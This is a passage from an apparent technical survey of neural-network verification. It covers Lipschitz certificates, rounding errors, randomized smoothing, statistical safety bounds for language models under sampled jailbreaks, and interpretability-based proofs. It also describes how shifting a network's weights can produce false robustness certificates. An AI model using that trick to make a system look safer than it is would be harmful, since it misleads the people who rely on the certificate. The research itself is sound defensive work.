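| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
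| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The two models with a cap of 8 enforced it in different ways. The last model matched the baseline's accuracy after training on four times as many tokens. Its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification, because dividing any ordinary margin by it leaves a radius of practically zero.

### How the bound reaches 10²⁶⁴

A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how such a number arises. The model has 12 layers, each with an attention block and a small feedforward network. Suppose every matrix stretches its input by the full factor of 16.

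The first step is to bound the activations. In an attention block, two consecutive matrices can multiply activation size by 16 × 16 = 256. The design divides the attention output by 3 and gives it a weight of 1/24, so the block multiplies the bound by 23/24 + 256/72, or about 4.5. The feedforward network multiplies it by about 10.4. Each layer therefore multiplies the bound by about 47, and after 12 layers it is about 10²⁰.

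The second step bounds the sensitivity. The attention formula multiplies the size of the values by the size of the queries or keys, so an attention block's Lipschitz bound grows with the square of the activation limit. The first attention block contributes a factor of about 2,700, and the last contributes about 10⁴⁰. Multiplying the factors for all 12 layers gives about 10²⁷⁴, an exponent close to the reported one. Because each layer's factor is larger than the one before, the exponent grows roughly with the square of the depth.

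On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model exceeded 160, although the calculation allows a typical size of 10²⁰. The calculation assumes that every matrix stretches its input as much as possible, which requires each matrix's output to point in the direction that the next one stretches most. The measurement suggests that the bound is extremely loose. It does not provide a better bound, because other inputs could produce larger activations, and even a model with small activations can react strongly to a small change in its input.

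On easier tasks, small Lipschitz bounds reduce accuracy much less. Newhouse and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 2 million parameters on Shakespeare's text. With a bound below 2, it had a lower prediction error than a published baseline with twice as many layers, although they note that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They also compared two small image classifiers, both about 45 percent accurate. The one trained with an optimizer called Muon and capped weights had a bound of 15, while the one trained with the more common AdamW and ordinary weight decay had a bound of 7,619.

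Later methods control the weights better, but mainly to make training more stable. In an experiment on a larger GPT-style model, *Musec* (2026) kept the spectral norms of the weight matrices below 10, whereas ordinary Muon let them grow to 300–400. Norms close to 10 would still be too large for a useful product bound, since a cap of 8 gave a bound of 10¹⁰⁵. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

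For text, Brau and colleagues describe a method that measures distance in token edits instead of small shifts in embeddings. It bounds how much each edit can change a classifier's output, so one forward pass can certify a number of edits that cannot change the answer.

### When rounding breaks a certificate

Like the guarantees of bound propagation, these certificates hold for exact arithmetic and not for the rounded calculations of a deployed network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether the slack in a Lipschitz bound is large enough to absorb the rounding errors. The certifier it used, from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025), calculates in exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof of correctness. The team built it after finding that rounding in an earlier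 program could produce a Lipschitz bound of 0 for a network that was not robust at all.

Murray found false certificates on all three image classifiers he tested. In each case, the certifier declared an input robust, but the deployed network gave a different answer for another input within the certified radius. The radii depended on the number format:

| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
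|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The 32-bit radii are too small to matter in practice. Murray searched for false certificates at the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3, using real test images and 32-bit arithmetic, and found none on the normally trained networks.

Murray could create such failures by changing the weights. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this barely changes the network and does not affect the Lipschitz bound. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the information in the original values. The modified network still classified 98.3 percent of test images correctly. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3,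 and he found counterexamples for 24 of them. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, 7.9 percent of those issued. Someone who supplies a network could therefore make it appear more robust than it is.

A larger K cannot solve this problem. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so a rounded network has no Lipschitz bound. Murray instead keeps the bound K for the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. His test for a radius ε is

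M - √2·K·ε - E₁ - E₂ > 0,

written here with the general bound √2·K, although his program uses a tighter constant for each pair of classes. E₁ limits the rounding error at the original input and E₂ limits it at every other input within the radius. The program computes both layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by roughly the layer's spectral norm and adds the new rounding error. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

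The next table gives certified accuracy for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, the program also runs each network in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the measurements to tighten the allowance. HIGGS is a physics dataset, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Network | Radius | Ignoring rounding | With rounding allowance | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
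| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large mainly because the inputs are large relative to the certified radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the input. Network size does not explain the loss, because the EMNIST network has the same architecture. Width has a smaller effect. As the HIGGS networks grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the share of certificates lost to the allowance rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but with the 64-bit measurements, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

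Accounting for rounding can reduce certified accuracy more with bound propagation than with Lipschitz certification. When Murray ran Müller and colleagues' GPU verifier on the CIFAR-10 network with a partial allowance for 32-bit rounding, certified accuracy fell from 41.3 to 3.0 percent.

Low precision remains a problem for large networks. Murray's error bounds are useful only if the number of inputs to each neuron, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, is well below 1, and his method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a relative rounding error of up to 1/256. For their largest network, with a width of 5,792, this product is about 23. In 32-bit arithmetic it would be 0.0003. Many chips add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves the analysis of that case to future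 work.

Brau and colleagues raise the related concern that low-precision training makes LipNeXt's claim that K = 1 depend on the arithmetic of the whole process. LipNeXt's 32 blocks contain 96 orthogonal factors. If each factor stretched vectors by up to 1 percent, the product bound on K would be 2.6, and every certified radius would shrink to 38 percent of its stated value.

Checking the matrices would close this gap. A common method, power iteration, approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes the certified radii too large. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and adds the rounding error of the calculation. This took 192 seconds for the widest HIGGS network, and the time grew about fourfold with each doubling of width. If that growth continued, checking the 64 matrices of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt would take roughly a day on the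 same laptop and would be needed only once.

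## Statistical certificates for large models

Lipschitz certification works well only if designers build the network around the bound, whereas statistical certificates work on any model that someone can run. A program runs the model on many random inputs, counts the results and calculates what they imply about inputs it has not tried. It doesn't analyze the weights, so the computing time is the number of samples multiplied by the time for one forward pass.

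### From random noise to a certified radius

The main statistical method for image classifiers is randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f returns most often on copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the certified radius that researchers now use.

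Suppose f returns class A on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, and an attacker shifts x by δ. The noisy copies shift by δ too, so points far out in the direction of δ become more common among them and points on the opposite side become rarer. The worst possible f therefore makes all its mistakes beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, on the side that δ points toward.

Only the noise along δ now matters, and it follows a one-dimensional bell curve. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The boundary then lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. After the shift, the share of copies that f assigns to A is

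Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Any other f keeps at least as many votes for A, so the radius holds for networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from p alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess A, then typically 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9 percent confidence. In the best case, f returns A on all n copies. The probability of this is pⁿ, so the program can rule out every p for which pⁿ is below 0.001. The lower limit is then 0.001^(1/n), or 0.999931 for 100,000 copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is about 3.8, the certified radius is about 3.8σ.

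No image can get a larger radius from that many samples, even if f returns A everywhere. The same calculation gives the ceiling for other sample sizes:

| Samples, all in agreement | Lower limit on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |
| 1 million | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ |
| 1 billion | 0.9999999931 | 5.7σ |

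Increasing the number of samples from 100,000 to a billion raises the largest radius that can be certified by only half. Adding noise raises it in proportion to the noise's standard deviation, σ, but also obscures the image. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, ordinary accuracy fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 44 percent at σ = 1.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation even for small networks. On the 32-layer network from the earlier estimates, 100,000 forward passes take about three quarters as much arithmetic as full CROWN. But the number of passes smoothing needs doesn't depend on the network, whereas full CROWN needs about one pass per neuron. Smoothing also stores no coefficients or slopes.

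### Results on ImageNet

An ordinary classifier performs badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided new training in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They used a single step of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to clean each noisy copy before an existing classifier labeled it. The proof treats the diffusion model, with 552 million parameters, and the classifier, with 305 million, as one black box.

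Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to both denoise and classify. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the 552-million-parameter denoiser and added an 87-million-parameter classifier. They searched for noise that the denoiser handled badly and trained the classifier on the denoiser's output. The table shows certified accuracy at four Euclidean radii.

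| Work | Images tested | Samples per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures, but with only 100 images, the 74 percent figure is uncertain by about 9 points either way. The lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance, while the improvement at radius 3 is much clearer. At radius 2, *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) had already beaten Carlini and colleagues by 9.9 points.

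These figures are far above those for deterministic certificates. LipNeXt's two-billion-parameter network, for example, certified 22.4 percent of images at radius 1.

Certifying the largest radii requires almost all noisy copies to receive the same label. With 10,000 samples and σ = 1, a certificate of radius 3 allows at most three exceptions. At smaller radii, fewer samples are often enough. When Lei and colleagues reduced the number of samples from 100,000 to 10,000 for one of their models, the time per image fell from 53 seconds to 6, and certified accuracy fell by at most one percentage point at radii up to 2.5.

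### Changes to every pixel

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies a Euclidean ball, but max-norm changes form a box, whose corners lie far from its centre. A Euclidean radius R therefore covers max-norm changes only up to R/√d in d dimensions. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so even the ceiling of 3.8 for σ = 1 covers only 2.5/255. Covering 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1, which at the same noise level requires about 12 billion samples, all classified the same way.

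Higher resolution does not always make this worse because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images stay recognizable under more noise. If a 224 × 224 image shows no more detail than a 56 × 56 one, averaging each block of 16 pixels recovers the smaller image and divides the noise by four. The larger image therefore stays recognizable under four times the noise, which offsets the fourfold increase in √d.

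### What a smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies to g, so users benefit only if the deployed system also runs g. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also describes the smoothed classifier as what is certified. Running g multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per prediction on ImageNet, and the program abstained on 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1 percent. An attacker can cause abstentions by altering an image so that the vote is nearly even.

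A confidence of 99.9 percent also means that a program certifying 10,000 images could issue about ten false certificates, while a sound verifier issues none. These errors come only from the random noise that the program draws. A correct certificate still covers every change within the radius, including one that an attacker has chosen.

### Conformal verification

Conformal methods give a weaker guarantee, which covers a random input from the set instead of every input. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a basic version. This version first samples some inputs and uses the network's outputs to choose the centre and proportions of a box. It then draws m new inputs from an assumed distribution, scores each by how far its output lies from the centre, and sorts the scores.

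The score of a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to fall at any of the m + 1 places in the order, so the probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest score is at least k/(m + 1). With m = 999 and k = 990, this is 99 percent. The program makes the box just large enough for the 990th score. If the output condition holds throughout the box, the network satisfies it on a new random input with a probability of at least 99 percent. This probability is an average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a box that is too small.

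The verifier NNV used a conformal statistical method in the competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that this method can scale better to large networks and inputs than NNV's sound methods. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a complement to sound analysis where deterministic verification is intractable.

Random samples can miss an attack that is easy to find. Suppose a classifier's margin changes by the sum of the changes to 3,072 pixel values, each between -ε and ε. An attacker who moves every value to its limit reduces the margin by 3,072ε. Independent, uniform random changes mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only 32ε. The attack is 96 standard deviations from the average, so no realistic number of samples would come close to it. A conformal method could correctly report that the property holds with 99 percent probability even though an attack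 using gradient steps would quickly find a violation.

### Certificates for language models

Smoothing counts how often a model gives each answer, so it needs a small set of possible answers, but language models produce free text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this for models that take both an image and text. A second model judges each response as harmful or harmless. The method keeps the text fixed, adds noise to the image and counts the labels. If p is the lower limit on the share of harmless responses, no image change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can make harmful responses the majority.

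The certificate applies only to the majority label. If p is 0.9, the radius is 1.28σ, but one noisy image in ten may still lead to a harmful response. The certificate also does not cover changes to the text. Seferis and colleagues calculate that this kind of certification can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual with little loss, which matters when each sample is a full response.

They also allow for errors by the judge. If it mislabels a share e of responses and q is the lower limit from its labels, the corrected limit is

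p = (q - e)/(1 - 2e).

When q is above one half and e is below one half, p is at least q, so they conclude that q is safe to use even if e is unknown. But the formula assumes that the judge makes both kinds of error equally often. Suppose 60 percent of responses are harmful, and the judge misses 40 percent of those but never mislabels a harmless one. It labels 64 percent of responses as harmless, so the program could certify the wrong majority.

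Other certificates bound the probability of a harmful response. *Lumos* (2025) tests Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which have about three and four billion parameters. For each prompt, it samples 50 jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training, and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe response. For Qwen, the bounds were 79.1 and 100 percent on one prompt, and 0 and 20.9 percent on another. Even the best result therefore allows for a harmful response to about one jailbreak in five. For Llama, the bounds on one prompt were 3.8 and 94.7 percent, a range too wide to be very informative. All these bounds apply only to the distribution from which the jailbreaks were sampled, so they do not cover new kinds of jailbreak.

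*C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper limit on the risk of unsafe text, and the limit holds with a probability of at least 1 - δ. It can also certify several settings of a text generator at once by dividing the permitted error δ among the tests. Without this division, if a developer tested 100 unsafe settings, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by mistake, about five would pass.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model responds harmfully to a single prompt. Their program concentrates on continuations that seem likely to lead to harm, which lets it find useful lower limits even when the probability is extremely small. Such a limit can prove that a danger exists, but supporting a safety claim requires an upper limit.

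A certificate also depends on the data used to produce it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) certifies models relative to human-labeled calibration data, and warns that any bias in the labels carries over to the certificate. The paper also cautions against relying too much on statistical certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

Smoothing can also apply to a model's weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses noise in the weights to certify that a model keeps its capabilities if fine-tuning moves the weights less than a certain distance.

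### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose a model fails on a share r of its inputs. The probability that N independent test inputs all pass is (1 - r)ᴺ, or about e^(-rN) when r is small. N clean tests rule out r at 95 percent confidence if this probability is below 0.05, which requires rN > ln 20, or about 3. N clean tests therefore cannot exclude failure rates below about 3/N, regardless of the model's size.

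For a model that answers a billion queries a day, the limit works out as follows:

| Clean tests | Failure rate still possible | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ruling out more than one failure a year would take about 1.1 trillion tests without a failure, or three years of traffic. The tests must also detect failures. If a judge catches only half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/N. For some narrow properties, exact analysis of output probabilities can establish lower limits than these.

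The calculation assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the tests. If one query in a trillion produces a dangerous response, ordinary traffic would contain such a query about once every three years. But an attacker can search for one, then send it repeatedly or publish it. The number of clean tests doesn't limit how quickly that search could succeed.

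## Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A proof covers every input in its specification, so it can rule out failures that are too rare for sampling to rule out. The verifiers described so far apply the same general procedure to every network. Someone who can explain how a particular network computes its answers may be able to write a much shorter proof about it, or turn it into a program that is easier to verify. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that networks learn.

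### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and proved a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. Each model has one attention head, no feedforward layer and about 8,300 weights.

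Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any weights, the calculation never returns more than the model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on one model therefore gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The argument is short, so the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation is used as the measure of the proof's length.

The longest proof runs the model on every input. Shorter proofs rely on an explanation of how the model works. In this model, the attention score rises steadily with the size of a number, so the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one less. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, so the model outputs the largest.

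The "cubic" proof uses only part of this explanation. It checks sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention computes a weighted average, so if the model is right on all the relevant sequences of this kind, it is also right on any mixture of them. The "sub-cubic" proofs also use the attention pattern, which lets them treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst case for that group. The names refer to how the proof's length grows with the vocabulary size, which is 64 here.

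The table shows average results for four numbers and for a longer version of the task with 20.

| Proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Accuracy proved | Operations, 20 numbers | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | Too long to run |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2²⁴ | 48.6% |

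With four numbers, the cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Making the proof another 16 times shorter weakens the guarantee by 25 points. There are about 10³⁶ possible sequences of 20 numbers, and the cubic proof covers them all in under two minutes. None of the transformer verifiers described earlier proved anything about every sequence of a given length.

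The refinement in the last row accounts for a dependence between terms that a simpler bound ignores. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f = y, g = -y and y runs from 0 to 10. The true minimum is 0, but minimizing f and g separately gives -10, because their minimums occur at different values of y. The refinement moves the average of one term into the other before minimizing, which gives 0 here. With four numbers, it doubled the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof could establish, at about the same length.

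The cubic proof would still be short enough to run with a realistic vocabulary. For 32,000 tokens and sequences of four, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would take a minute and a half on the accelerator assumed earlier. But this estimate assumes a model with one layer and an equally simple explanation, and no useful language model has either.

An accuracy bound is also a weak basis for a safety claim. A bound of 95.3 percent leaves about 790,000 of the 17 million sequences unproved, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong on average. If the aim were to rule out a rare dangerous output, any of the unproved inputs could still produce it.

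### Errors from unexplained weights

The shortest proofs have loose bounds because no explanation accounts for every detail of the weights. Gross and colleagues examined this problem in the attention scores of one model. These scores form a 64 × 64 matrix, the product of four weight matrices. One simple pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", accounts for almost all of the matrix. Its singular value, which measures its strength, is about 7,440, and the next largest is below 15.

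To save operations, a sub-cubic proof avoids multiplying the four matrices in full. It removes the leading patterns from each matrix, handles them exactly and bounds the effect of what remains. The remainder looks like noise, and its true effect is small. It changes the difference between two scores in the same row by less than 1.85, while the scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 7. The proof has to establish this without computing the full product, and the available shortcuts give very different answers:

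| How the proof bounds the remainder | Bound | Compared with the step between consecutive numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 steps |
| Best shortcut found | 5.67 | 0.8 steps |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four matrices | 43 | 6 steps |
| Use a shortcut whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights | 97 | 14 steps |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 steps |

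The last bound is useless, since 0 and 63 are only 63 steps apart. Across all 151 models, replacing the tighter kind of shortcut with the one in the fourth row reduced the average proven accuracy from 67.5 to 31.6 percent.

IBP's bounds are loose for the same reason. The small errors in the four matrices mostly cancel when the matrices are multiplied, but bounding each matrix separately means assuming that the errors all reinforce one another. In this model, multiplying the matrices solves the problem in very few operations, but deeper networks have nonlinear steps between their matrices. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that linear layers collapse into a single matrix, but not if there are ReLUs between them.

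Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such noise does not build up across layers. If so, bounding the noise would take a long calculation, even with an excellent explanation of the main algorithm. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees, but such an estimate would not be a proof.

### Larger models and narrower claims

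Later studies applied the same approach to other networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Its verifier builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. Its symmetry means one forward pass is enough to check it. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized network's scores, and counts the inputs on which the idealized network's margin is larger than this bound.

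This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running all 14,400 inputs. The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks, but about half received a bound of zero. Many of those did not follow the explanation. Among the 55 networks that did, the average bound was 91.7 percent. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of zero every time. A high bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound may be due to a weak proof rather than a wrong explanation.

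Yip and colleagues studied the feedforward layer of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. They found that its 512 neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. This explanation let them bound the relative error of the approximation without running every input. Any bound below 1 is informative, and theirs were between 0.48 and 0.70. The true errors were only 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are much larger because they add up the sizes of the rectangles' errors, which partly cancel in the real network.

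In all three studies, people had to work out the explanation and write the proof strategy by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this and tests parts of it on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. It is the largest model in the main experiments of this line of work. The method uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the model's activations at many layers from one shared list of features. A general procedure can then turn any crosscoder into a proof.

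The method tracks the crosscoder's error from layer to layer. If ε is the error so far and K is the next layer's Lipschitz constant, the new error is at most Kε plus the error the crosscoder introduces in that layer. This bound can grow quickly. If each layer tripled it and added 0.1, a bound starting at zero would reach 328 after eight layers. The bounds are informative for single feedforward layers but not for the whole model.

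Part of each layer's error arises because several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 80 percent, while reconstruction error rose by only 20 percent. This makes the errors easier to bound but does not yet produce a useful bound for the full model. The study gives explicit formulas only for feedforward layers and leaves most of the work on attention and layer normalization to future research.

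Other recent work reaches larger models by proving less about them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) treats a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The method first removes normalization and replaces some attention heads with programs. It then verifies a small circuit that closes quotation marks, over 1,280 prompts. A computer could easily run the model on that many prompts, so the benefit is confirming how the circuit works. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about the internal mechanisms of pretrained transformers from one input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. Neither paper bounds a large model's accuracy over all its inputs.

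### Extracting a program

The alternative is to extract the network's algorithm as ordinary code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated this for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as a hidden state. Its method, MIPS, looks for hidden states that form clusters or a regular grid, and labels them with bits or whole numbers. It then tabulates how the labels change at each step and searches for a short formula that fits the table.

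In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, MIPS found four clusters, one for each combination of the current digit of the answer and the carry. The program it extracted uses the usual school method, carrying a 1 whenever at least two of the three incoming bits are 1.

MIPS extracted a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers excluded every task that the networks had not learned perfectly, so the success rate for arbitrary tasks would be lower. MIPS extracted programs for addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and for the parity of the last three bits but not the last four. Some networks had hidden states too noisy for an exact table, and others stored information as continuous values. The largest hidden state in the study had only 81 numbers.

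*Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from small transformers designed for the purpose. It tested seven one-layer designs on three tasks, with three training runs for each combination. Extraction succeeded in all three runs for 10 of the 21 combinations and in none for the other 11. Errors were large in the failed runs, which suggests that those designs could not learn the task at all.

In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who worked on MIPS, presents the addition program as an example of provably correct machine learning. His team translated it into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it adds correctly. Tegmark says the result covers "any numbers whatsoever", but the theorem in the paper by Michaud and colleagues covers only 10-bit numbers. These form about a million pairs, so a computer could also have checked them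 one by one.

The proof covers the program but not the network, and only tests connect the two. This is enough if people run the program and discard the network, as Tegmark proposes, but not if they keep running the network.

Tests can also miss errors in an extracted program. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) found counterexamples for programs that had scored perfectly on sampled tests. One program it examined correctly counted seven occurrences of an item but had no label for the answer "seven".

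Researchers can prove that a program and a network agree, at least for simple networks. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) divides all allowed inputs into logical cases and, much as IBP does, computes intervals guaranteed to contain the network's values in each case. In one example, a network computes whether a person has a father. Its output lies between -8.4355 and -8.4354 if there is no father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 if there is one. The sign of the output therefore always matches the extracted rule, so a theorem about the rule also holds for the network.

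Tegmark expects extraction to help with large language models too. He predicts that most of their roughly trillion parameters store facts, so only the algorithms, a small part of the model, would need proofs. The successes so far involve networks with a few dozen hidden values or a single layer, which is very little evidence for his prediction about models this large.

### What AI theorem provers can change

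Tegmark also predicts that AI will transform formal verification. In January 2025, *From Scientific Texts to Verifiable Code* reported that AI systems for writing verified code could barely handle programs with a single loop. That assessment is now badly out of date, because AI systems have since settled famous open problems in mathematics, in some cases with computer-checked proofs. So it is reasonable to assume that AI can take over much of the proof work that people have done by hand. Whether this makes large networks verifiable depends on whether short proofs about them exist.

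The optimistic argument starts from the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark notes that a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python, so people could trust a proof far too long for them to read. *BlockCert* (2025) applies a similar idea to pieces of transformers, attaching certificates that a small program can check.

A shortage of good ideas from people has also clearly limited the results so far. One refinement doubled the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove with about two million operations, and the new explanation by Wu and colleagues raised the average bound from zero to 50.4 percent. An AI system could search for such improvements separately for every model. Better ideas also save more time than faster hardware in branch and bound.

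The pessimistic argument is that some true properties of a network may have no short proof, however capable the prover. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but a proof that none exists may have to be very long. Exact verification is NP-complete, so if every true property of a ReLU network had a short proof, meaning one of polynomial length, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. Most computer scientists believe they differ. Like the NP-completeness result, this argument concerns only the worst case. The suspicion of Gross and colleagues about unexplained noise is closer to the practical problem, but it remains a conjecture.

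To help separate the two explanations, researchers could give an AI prover the models that find the largest of four numbers, limit its proofs to two million operations, and see how far it can raise the bound above 70.2 percent. A large increase would show that people had missed better proofs. If several strong provers made no progress, short proofs would seem to be rare. Repeating the test on larger networks would show how the required proof length grows.

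AI could also avoid the problem by changing what needs to be proved. In Tegmark's preferred plan, a person writes a specification, and an AI system produces both a tool that meets it and the proof. The AI system could then choose a design that has a short proof, just as IBP training produces networks with tight bounds. People would still have to check that the specification matches what they want, a task that *From Scientific Texts to Verifiable Code* also leaves to them. A specification for addition takes one line, but nobody has written one for the general behaviour of a language model.

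## Properties provable without bounding the whole network

Some properties can be proved without bounding how a network responds to a whole set of inputs. The proof may only need to cover the text a model produces, the record of a single run, or the software that acts on the output. Model size then matters much less. Researchers have produced such proofs for models with up to 400 billion parameters, but these proofs establish much less about the model's behaviour.

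### Formats enforced during generation

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and separate software then picks one. Constrained decoding changes that software so that it sets to zero the probability of every token that would break a required format before each pick.

Suppose a reply must be a date such as 2026-12-05, and each token is one character. After "2026-" the software allows only 0 or 1, and after "2026-1" only 0, 1 or 2. If the rules always leave at least one way to finish, every finished reply has the right format, whatever the weights are. The proof concerns only the rules, which may fit on a page. At each step the software needs one yes-or-no entry per vocabulary token, which takes far less work than the billions of multiplications in a forward pass, so model size doesn't limit the method.

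*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes such rules in a design for checking commercial language model services. The design lets a client confirm that the provider applied the rules.

The guarantee covers only the form of a reply. The reply "2026-02-31" fits the pattern but is not a date, and a real date can still be the wrong answer. A limit on length can also cut a reply off before it is complete. As Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER*, anyone can run a model without the constraint once its developer publishes the weights.

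### The probability of a bad reply

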